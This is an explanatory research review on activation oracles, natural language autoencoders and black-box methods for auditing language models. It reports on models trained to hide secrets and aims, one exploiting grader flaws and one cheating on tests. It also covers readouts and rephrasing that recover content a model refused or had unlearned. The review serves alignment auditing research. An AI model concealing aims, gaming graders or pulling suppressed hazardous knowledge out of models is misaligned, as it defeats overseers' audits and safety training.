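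Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their activation oracles and got better results. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to name an attribute such as the person's favorite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the training made no clear difference for that model.

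The researchers had trained these oracles on the original models, before the targets learned about the invented people, and shuffling had removed most of the clues in the names. So the oracles probably read some of the targets' knowledge. The secret-word results support this too. But most answers in both tests were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

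### Same words, different states

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the words the same and change the problem the model is reasoning about. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B problems that were either complete or missing something, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both kinds of problem. They gave the oracle activations from these phrases and asked it whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

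It also did poorly at detecting when the model had changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of 0.60. Some such results may understate what oracles can do. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On another test of the same behaviour, an oracle's accuracy was only 50%, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues themselves found a case that text inversion can't easily explain. When they pushed the target's activations slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the target's text still looked normal.

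These experiments do not show whether oracles would help with problems that nobody designed to test them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary use and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrongly stated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30.

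They then asked an AI agent to predict the effects of such edits, either from the transcript alone or with a readout as well. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The readouts usually described the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The agent could already see most of the rest in the transcript.

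### Confabulation and how to check for it

The wording of a question can shift an oracle's scores by about 10%, and it can also supply material for a confabulated answer. One of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained had to explain a model's response to a question about electronic locks, and it invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

Natural language autoencoders confabulate without being prompted by a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested when this happens by running the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and having a smaller model check its claims against the texts. The texts supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, an explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage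 didn't mention.

The researchers also generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text. Claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Repetition can filter out random errors, but a reader that strongly associates Korean history with one chronicle may name it at every token. Sampling several answers from an oracle has the same limitation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that an oracle's accuracy on secret words rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. About a fifth of the cases met that threshold. The filter worked well for an arbitrary secret word, but repeated samples could also agree on an answer that comes from the oracle's own priors.

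A third check uses the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

A false claim can help reconstruct an activation. Suppose the subject of Korean court history shifts the activation by 0.3, and each king adds a shift of 0.02 in his own direction. If the explanation omits both, the squared error is 0.3² + 0.02² = 0.0904. If it gives only the subject, the error is 0.02² = 0.0004. If it names only the wrong king, the reconstructor can still infer the subject, and the error is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. Naming the wrong king is therefore slightly worse than giving only the subject, but far better than giving neither.

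Independent tests have found even more confabulation in smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations. But a different model, given only the explanations, picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat.

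In one of their examples, the source text gave a performer's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three different names, all wrong. Someone looking for private information would have learned what kind of information the text contained, but not the information itself.

The figures of 76% to 93% count some privileged information as confabulation, so they don't measure how often the explanations are wrong about the model. If an explanation correctly reported that a model suspected a test, but the text never mentioned one, the judge would have to call the claim unsupported. The figures are more informative about names and quotations, which an explanation usually attributes to the text.

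In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in a released autoencoder's explanations with false alternatives, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction changed. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But linear probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject, which suggests that the activations lacked many of the details and the verbalizer filled them in.

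A good reconstruction score can't rule this out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the score doesn't depend on what the words mean to an outside reader. Suppose every explanation swapped the words "safe" and "dangerous", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would be the same, but the explanations would mislead readers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar philosophical argument that text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

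Denamganaï tested whether this happens in practice. For each of about 95 conversations, he had a model write a true account and several close alternatives with one or two false claims. A judge model then ranked the accounts using either the autoencoder's explanation or the transcript. To correct for clues in the accounts themselves, he also measured the judge's score with evidence from the wrong conversation, and used it as a floor:

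gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the judge scores 0.60 with the right evidence and 0.45 with the wrong evidence, the gain is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. The judge gained 12% from the explanations for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model, compared with 92–100% from the transcripts. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing which account of that conversation was true.

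Better training can reduce the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training, which substantially improved accuracy on claims the text could confirm or refute. When the same reward was used throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The reward also can't directly train a verbalizer to describe a model's unstated thoughts accurately, because the judge can't check those descriptions.

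### The reply from interventions and unprompted descriptions

Defenders of natural language autoencoders can point to experiments in which researchers edited the explanations. Changing a rabbit to a mouse changed the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, and changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model give odd numbers more often. It would be surprising for the edits to have the predicted effects if the explanations were just guesses.

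However, the rhyme edit worked only about half the time. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one built from the edited explanation, instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. An edit also tests the reconstructor as much as the verbalizer, so adding a "mouse" direction might produce a mouse even if the original explanation had mentioned the rabbit by luck. The reward experiment is stronger evidence because its edit didn't name the answer it was meant to produce.

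Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description deserves more weight than an answer, because the verbalizer has no question to guess from. This removes one source of error, but the verbalizer can still draw on its own knowledge.

For example, in their audit of the model trained to exploit its grader, the verbalizer's explanations sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about the grader's flaws, even on very general prompts. The verbalizer's training data didn't include the documents about this study, but it had started as a copy of the audited model and so had implicit knowledge of them. This may not matter to an auditor, since the finding reveals what the model had learned either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular activation contained.

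A reader can also inherit a model's tendency to suppress information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, oracles trained on top of a secret-keeping model rarely recovered that model's secret word. A shared origin can therefore make a reader miss information in the activation, as well as report information that isn't there.

Some of the best evidence for the defenders comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate when it read an autoencoder's explanations of four to eight activations from the text than when it read the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The activations seem to contain information about the writer that Qwen can't readily report.

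This information still comes from the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 could infer it from the text much more accurately. The verbalizer also had a lot of training that the Qwen model reading the text did not, which may have taught it to mention such traits. A stricter comparison would give the text to a Qwen model with similar training. But the result shows that explanations can add to what a model says when someone simply asks it.

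### Separating the target's knowledge from the reader's

The same problem affects experiments on suppressed information. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs while a censored Qwen3 model answered questions about them. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts. It sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because its further training had weakened the censorship. An ordinary Qwen3 that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts.

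*Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?* reports that an activation oracle produced content its target had refused to give. There was some evidence that the oracle decoded this content from the target's activations, but the author could not fully distinguish this from the oracle answering by itself.

The source of the content affects what a developer should do. If the content came from the target's activations, the target still holds what its developer tried to suppress, and removing that knowledge would help. If the reader supplied the content, removing it from the target would achieve little, and the developer would need to restrict the reader instead.

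Three controls can help separate these explanations. One is to use a reader that lacks the knowledge, as in the experiments with invented people. This is difficult for widely known facts, because readers usually start as copies of their targets and don't work well across models. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged about 8% on the questions about topics such as currencies and athletes, compared with 64% for a reader built from Llama. Researchers can instead copy the target to make the reader, then teach the target new facts.

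As another control, researchers ask the reader the same question but give it activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, the reader is probably guessing from the question. If it changes, the answer depends on the activations, but the reader may be using them only to recover the input and then answering from what it learned in training.

The remaining control is a target that never learned the fact. It processes the same text as the original target, so a reader that relies on text inversion should give the same answer for both. Researchers should also ask the reader about facts that both targets learned, to check that it can decode the second target's activations. A target that has been through unlearning is a poor substitute because it may still encode the fact.

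The table shows the results to expect if a correct answer comes from only one source:

| Source of the answer | Reader lacks the fact | Activations swapped | Target never learned the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's knowledge | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Answer stated in the input | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Reader recovers the input and answers it | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Reader guesses from the question | Wrong | Right | Right |

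No single control separates all four sources, but each source produces a different pattern of results across the three controls. An answer may draw on several sources, so researchers would need to compare accuracy over many questions.

They could do this without handling hazardous material by teaching a target invented facts and then training it to withhold them. The experiments with secret words and shuffled biographies come closest to this so far, and they suggest that oracles can sometimes read a word or short fact that only the target has learned. Long instructions would be a much harder test, because a reader that gets the subject right but the details wrong could produce instructions that look convincing but don't work.

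## Whether reading internals finds more than questioning the model

Readouts make the most difference, both to honesty checks and to the risk of leaks, where questioning fails. If an auditor could get the same fact by asking, a readout adds little to an honesty check, even when only the target model knows the fact. It also adds little to the risk of a leak, because anyone who can read a model's activations can usually question the model too.

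Researchers call methods black-box if they use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if they use its internals. Black-box methods go beyond ordinary conversation: some pressure the model with elaborate requests, and others constrain the form of the reply so that the model continues a text instead of answering freely. A company that hosts a model can block users from constraining replies this way, but not on copies that people have downloaded.

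### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues compared reading a model's internals with questioning it, using models whose secrets they knew. Besides the gender model, they trained two other kinds of model to use a piece of information while concealing it.

One kind of model plays a guessing game about a secret word. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints and rejects wrong guesses. For "gold", the hints mention Olympic victories and wedding rings. The word never appears in the conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The researchers used another 150 examples to train the model to refuse demands for the word.

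The other kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction. Its prompt contains an ordinary question and a secret instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits that many readers can't understand. The model learns to obey the instruction, for example by explaining the history of smartphones in the style of a telegram, without revealing what the code means. Training used about 43,000 examples of following instructions and 5,000 of concealing them.

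The gender model had 500 examples that depend on the user's gender and 225 that teach concealment.

The researchers then checked that the models used their secrets. They asked each word model to choose any word and hint at it, and a judge model rated how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. They gave the instruction model encoded instructions that were not in its training data. The gender model answered the two-choice questions described earlier. All three kinds did much better than the original models, and about as well as the originals when the prompt stated the secret.

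### What the auditor could find

The auditor was a smaller language model, with four or eight billion parameters. The researchers chose a weak auditor because people may one day have to oversee models more capable than any trusted overseer. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. It saw one exchange with the model and the output of one method, then made one guess at the word or the gender. For the encoded instruction, it made five guesses, and a judge scored the closest one for similarity in meaning, so those scores are not percentages of correct answers.

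The exchanges came from two sets of questions. Standard questions are ordinary requests, such as asking the word model for a hint or asking the gender model how to improve posture at a desk. Direct questions ask for the secret, and the model usually refuses. The researchers tried the black-box methods only on the direct questions.

| Information given to the auditor | Word, standard | Word, direct | Instruction, standard | Instruction, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
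|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 | 4 | 19 | 21 | 68 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| Tokens most similar to SAE features | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
| Best method that constrains the reply | – | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 |

On direct questions, methods that constrain the reply performed far better than the others for the encoded instruction and clearly better for gender. White-box methods also improved on using the exchange alone, but by less, and none was best in every case. The logit lens was among the best methods for the word but among the worst for the instruction. Other black-box methods, such as filling the prompt with examples of secrets being revealed, had little effect.

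Almost nothing worked when the auditor asked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the black-box methods' failure to training that strongly suppressed one English token. Variants that did not depend on that token did notably better, so the model had retained the word.

The researchers also ran the white-box methods on the original models, which had never learned the secrets. For standard questions about the word, the auditor's success fell from 42% with the exchange alone to between 9% and 30%, because the extra output misled it. For gender, success stayed at or below chance. Only for the encoded instruction did one method give a small gain, from 24% to 27%, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. The gains in the table therefore came mostly from what the models had learned in training.

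The researchers took the word model's activations from the formatting tokens that mark the start of the reply, before the model had written anything. The word was already readable there, which also rules out a readout that merely decodes the hints.

### Why a refusal may leave nothing to read

The best white-box score for the secret word fell from 85% on standard questions to 4% on direct ones. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model has to represent "gold" in some form to give a hint about it, but only has to recognise a demand for the word to refuse it. When the model refuses, the word may therefore stay in the weights and never enter the activations, in which case even a perfect readout of the activations would miss it.

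Results from the other two models show that this depends on the secret as well as the refusal. White-box scores for gender and for the encoded instruction were about the same on both sets of questions, and often slightly higher on the direct ones. The encoded instruction is always in the prompt, where the researchers read the activations of its tokens. They read the user's gender from words such as "my", where the model seems to represent it even when the answer doesn't require it. Of the three secrets, only the secret word depends on the model having a reason to recall it.

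Some trace of the word survives in refusals. The activation oracles built by Karvonen and colleagues named it 21% of the time using the same kind of direct question, compared with 7% for the best black-box method in the table. The oracles read the activations of the whole prompt, so they could pick up a signal at tokens that the logit lens had not examined. They also matched or beat the best black-box method on gender, but they scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 97% for constraining the reply.

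An auditor can avoid much of the problem by asking a question that makes the model use its secret. But choosing that question requires some idea of what the secret is. Asking for a hint, for example, would not make a model that was hiding the user's gender use that information. An auditor who reads activations therefore still needs good questions, because the questions determine what information the activations contain.

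### Traces left by narrow training

The way researchers train a model organism can make its secret unusually easy to read. A good white-box score on such a model is then weaker evidence that the method would find secrets that arise in other ways.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain what goes wrong. They compared 33 model organisms, including six that guard a secret word, with the same models before the special training. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

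δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

Although the web texts had nothing to do with the training, δ often revealed the subject of the training. If a model had learned to use its secret only when relevant, its δ should contain little information about that secret. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers converted its δ into tokens, they got words such as "culinary". When they added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

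The likely cause is overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so on other texts. Suppose the loss on cake texts is lowest when the model shifts its activations by 1 in the cake direction, and the loss on other texts is lowest with no shift. If a share p of the training texts is about cakes and the model applies the same shift s to every text, the average loss is

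L = p(s − 1)² + (1 − p)s²

which is lowest when s = p. With cake texts alone, p is 1 and the model applies the full shift everywhere. With ten unrelated texts for each cake text, p is 1/11 and the best constant shift is only 0.09. The model then does much better to learn when cakes are relevant.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of the trained model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their own training texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if δ represents overfitting.

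Such traces can make white-box methods look much better than they are. An AI agent that could see the analysis of δ and ask five questions identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the activations did so for 39%. This advantage reflects how researchers make model organisms more than it reflects models in general, because the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant left little or no readable trace.

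Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the effect. Even one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the agents could on average identify no more than the general subject. A drawback is that some models also learned the false facts less well, which in itself makes those facts harder to detect.

Cywiński and colleagues trained their models on ten times as much unrelated chat as conversation about the secrets, and the models still used their secrets. This makes it less likely that the white-box scores in the table come from constant traces of the secrets. The results for the secret word support this. A constant trace of "gold" would be readable in a refusal even if the model didn't need to recall the word, but the white-box methods did well only on standard questions, when the model was using it.

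The same concern applies to a smaller precursor, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, May 2025). Its 20 word models were trained only on the guessing game, so constant traces may have raised the white-box scores. Every method had ten attempts per model and succeeded if any attempt was right. The logit lens's top word was right for 35% of the models, and its top five words included the secret for 75%. A separate language model that guessed from the hints succeeded for 95%.

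Methods that constrain the reply worked on 15% of those models at the start of the game and on 70% after three turns. Playing may have led the models to recall the word. If so, black-box methods also depend on recall. The researchers doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model hiding an objective, because it would have no reason to give hints.

### Looking for a hidden aim

A hidden aim is harder to find than a hidden word because an auditor may see many of its effects without recognising their common cause. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced a model for testing this, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed flaws in its grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new contest on it in May 2026.

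The model's training had two stages. The first used documents about an invented Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that graders of AI systems supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor because it did not know about the earlier work. It could talk to the model being audited and, depending on the version of the contest, could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The auditor won only if its report went beyond listing odd habits and established that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in graders.

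Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The auditor then read the autoencoder's explanations of the activations throughout the reply, some of which described the habit as a known bias of graders.

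Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version, which fits their lack of a feature for exploiting the grader.

Natural language autoencoders didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the habits, either. The auditor could find them through conversation, and the readout helped explain them. This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal something that questioning misses.

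The evidence has some weaknesses. Most auditors with the readout still failed. The researchers also chose to read a layer where earlier work had found a feature for biased graders. Autoencoders trained at a later layer revealed specific habits but not the aim behind them, and an auditor facing an unknown secret wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers took their grading rules from an earlier contest and added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. That seems reasonable, but the clause favours the kind of evidence a readout provides.

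Access to training data can be more useful than either kind of access to the model. Auditors who could search only the documents from the first stage often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the readout did not help them further. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse. They assumed the problem came from the second stage and mostly searched there. The readout did raise their success rate.

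### A wider range of hidden behaviours

Testing one model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stricter method for half of each group.

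An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Adding methods that constrain the output made no difference, partly because the agent often didn't use them or used them badly. Success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% with the three best tools in the study, which used a helper model to generate varied inputs for the same methods.

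White-box tools helped less, and only with some models. Among models given the milder concealment training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents but made little difference on those trained on demonstrations. On models given the stricter concealment training, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with conversation alone. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

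White-box tools sometimes helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Conversation alone revealed this in one of 16 attempts on one version. A sparse autoencoder raised that to eight and an activation oracle to 14, but two of the black-box tools with a helper model reached 15. No white-box tool helped to find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers, which one black-box tool found in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

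Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about coding. A stronger agent might have followed up on the clue. In other cases the output itself was misleading. When the researchers pushed a model's activations in an "honest" direction, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success fell to 22.3%.

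The way the models learned their behaviours also inflates the results of black-box methods. The most successful tool has the model continue plain text outside the conversation format, and it found the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents. These models had learned their behaviour from plain text, so the tool was well suited to recovering that text. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter concealment training, no tool of any kind beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

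### Which secrets favour which access

Questioning works best when the secret is short and the model will state it if the reply format leaves room for little else. The encoded instruction and the user's gender are both secrets of this kind. Facts that censored models deny may be too, since simple questioning did well on them and sparse autoencoders did not. For such secrets, readouts add little to the risk of leaks from a downloadable model, because questioning is already an easier way to extract them. Varied questioning also has an advantage when a behaviour appears only in particular situations, because a readout has nothing to detect until a prompt creates one.

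Reading internals has an advantage when the model is using information that its reply doesn't show. The auditor could infer almost nothing about the user's gender from advice about posture, but a sparse autoencoder raised its success rate from 52% to 85%. A developer could use a readout in this way on past conversations, where it's too late to ask another question. Readouts also seem better suited to finding the reason for a known behaviour, as in the contest on the hidden aim. If the model holds a secret in its weights but isn't using it, a readout can't find the secret until a prompt makes the model use it.

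These conclusions come from models with artificial secrets and fairly light training to conceal them. Methods that constrain the reply may do much worse on a model that has learned to resist them, and reading internals would then matter more to auditors and to people looking for suppressed information. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether models that keep secrets better would give the same result. A fairer test would use models that resist every questioning method the auditor can try and that acquired their secrets through varied training in several stages.

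Both sides would also need the same chance to adjust their methods. On the gender model, ten versions of a method that constrains the reply had success rates between 45% and 88% in preliminary tests, and the researchers used the best one. They also chose layers for the white-box methods by trying several. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't make either choice this way, so researchers should choose their methods using one set of secrets and test them on very different ones.

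The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the audited model and then receives a good deal of extra training. That training may weaken the copy's tendency to conceal information, in which case part of the auditor's success comes from the weaker concealment rather than from reading internals. Researchers could check this by giving another copy the same amount of training on ordinary text and letting the auditor question it.

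The comparison should also account for the effort each method takes. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found that an earlier agent solved the contest on the hidden aim 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Those agents had interpretability tools as well as conversation, but repeated attempts also help when an auditor can only question the model. If one investigation without a natural language autoencoder succeeds 3% of the time, at least one of five independent investigations will succeed 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵). That is about the success rate of a single investigation with the readout, although somebody would still have to recognise which of the five reports was right. A readout that needs hundreds of tokens to explain one activation should therefore have to outperform an auditor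 who uses the same amount of computation to ask more questions.

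## Whether unlearning removes information or only hides it

If neither questioning a model nor reading its activations reveals a piece of information, the information may be well hidden or may no longer be there. Unlearning is meant to remove it. Developers collect a forget set, which is text on the subject the model should lose, and a retain set of other text. They then train the finished model to do badly on the forget set without getting worse on the retain set.

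### How unlearning methods work

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Suppose a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.8 as the founding year of the World Health Organization. The loss is 0.22, and pushing the probability down to 0.01 raises it to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so training keeps pushing after the word has become very unlikely, and the damage can spread to other subjects. Gradient difference, a common variant, therefore adds the ordinary loss on the retain set with a weight α:

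L = −L(forget) + α · L(retain)

Preference-style objectives come from a kind of training that shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same question. In the version that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes, the better answer is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the worse answer is the text to forget. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses only the text to forget. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is an adjustable setting, the loss is

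L = (2/β) · ln(1 + r^β)

With β at 1, the push on the logarithm of the probability has a strength of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the current probability divided by the original one. This strength starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 once the probability is a tenth of what it was, whereas under gradient ascent it stays at 1.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, targets the activations instead of the answers. Let h(x) be the original model's activation on a text x at one chosen layer, and h′(x) the activation of the model in training. RMU picks a random direction u and a length c, and minimises a loss with two parts:

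L(forget) = average of ‖h′(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L(retain) = average of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖² over the retain set

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

The forget term drives activations on the chosen subject towards a meaningless point, while the retain term holds all other activations in place.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early form of this method, in which the target was the original activation shifted away from "expert" and towards "novice". It also introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge without being very hazardous themselves. The method cut the biology score of Zephyr 7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But training changed the weights of just three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers remained.

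### Why a low score is not enough

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard than a low score. Suppose the correct founding year had been 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning removes the answer, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The standard applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

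A model can get every question wrong and still reveal the information it was meant to unlearn. If unlearning has taught it to avoid the correct year, "1948", in particular, anyone can identify that year by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different years.

A model that behaves as if it had never learned a subject may still retain it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so it had kept much of what it needed for Korean. The same happened with multiplication and division.

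Researchers have therefore looked beyond the score by reading the model's middle layers, steering its activations, rephrasing the questions, or retraining it on some of the facts to see whether others return.

### Reading the middle layers

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal used ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, an open model. ROME edits one fact at a time by changing a single layer. They then applied the logit lens, which converts middle-layer activations into likely words, to 587 facts with one-token answers. The lens recovered up to 38% of the facts when the answer could be any of 20 candidates, and up to 18% when only one candidate was allowed.

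Twenty candidate answers is a lot for a question such as which country someone is a citizen of, because the person's name already narrows down the options. Some of the recoveries may therefore be guesses. Comparing the results with those from a model that never knew the facts would show how many.

Patil and colleagues then changed the editing objective so that the middle layers also became uninformative. Recovery with the lens fell to 2.4%, but rephrased questions still recovered 28% of the facts, down from 29%. An auditor who checked only the middle layers would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

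RMU has a similar effect on probes. *The WMDP Benchmark* reported that linear probes could not recover the hazardous knowledge after unlearning, and Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. This is expected because RMU pushes all activations on a subject towards the same point, which leaves little for a probe to detect even if the weights still contain the knowledge.

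### Steering and rephrasing

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it answers. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, tried this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and measured how well the frequency of an answer's words predicted whether it was right. The AUROC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model, and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. Since chance is 0.5, the unlearned model was leaking some answers even without steering.

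Steering failed on narrower facts. It did not help another model answer 40 questions about two invented authors it had learned about and then unlearned. Where ROME had replaced a true fact with a false one, steering made the false answer less likely but did not bring back the true one. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a broad subject like Harry Potter has many internal links that steering can restore, while an isolated fact has few. Unlearning or editing may also have removed some of the isolated facts.

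Jang and colleagues focused on rephrasing, testing eight unlearning methods on three model families with the WMDP biology questions. Zephyr originally answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, but only about 30% after unlearning with either RMU or ELM. One kind of rephrasing raised the ELM version's score to 57.3%, and probes could then read the answers too. No rephrasing made much difference to the RMU version. Four other methods also resisted rephrasing, but the models had lost some general ability, which may partly explain why they answered badly however the question was worded.

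Part of RMU's low score came from how the model formatted its answers. It gave one of the four permitted letters only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were right. Jang and colleagues still concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly, but retraining gives a different result.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Retraining a model to test whether it still holds unlearned facts may teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by dividing facts, such as the years of different twentieth-century events, into two groups that share little information. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. Knowing the year of one event rarely helps anyone guess the year of another, so any facts the model recovers in the second group must have survived in the weights.

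They used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and compared the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after retraining

If the original model reaches 80% and the unlearned model 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. On Llama 3 8B, the rate was at least 88% for gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on incorrect answers. This held for all three sets of facts the model had learned in its initial training. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back most of the unlearned years.

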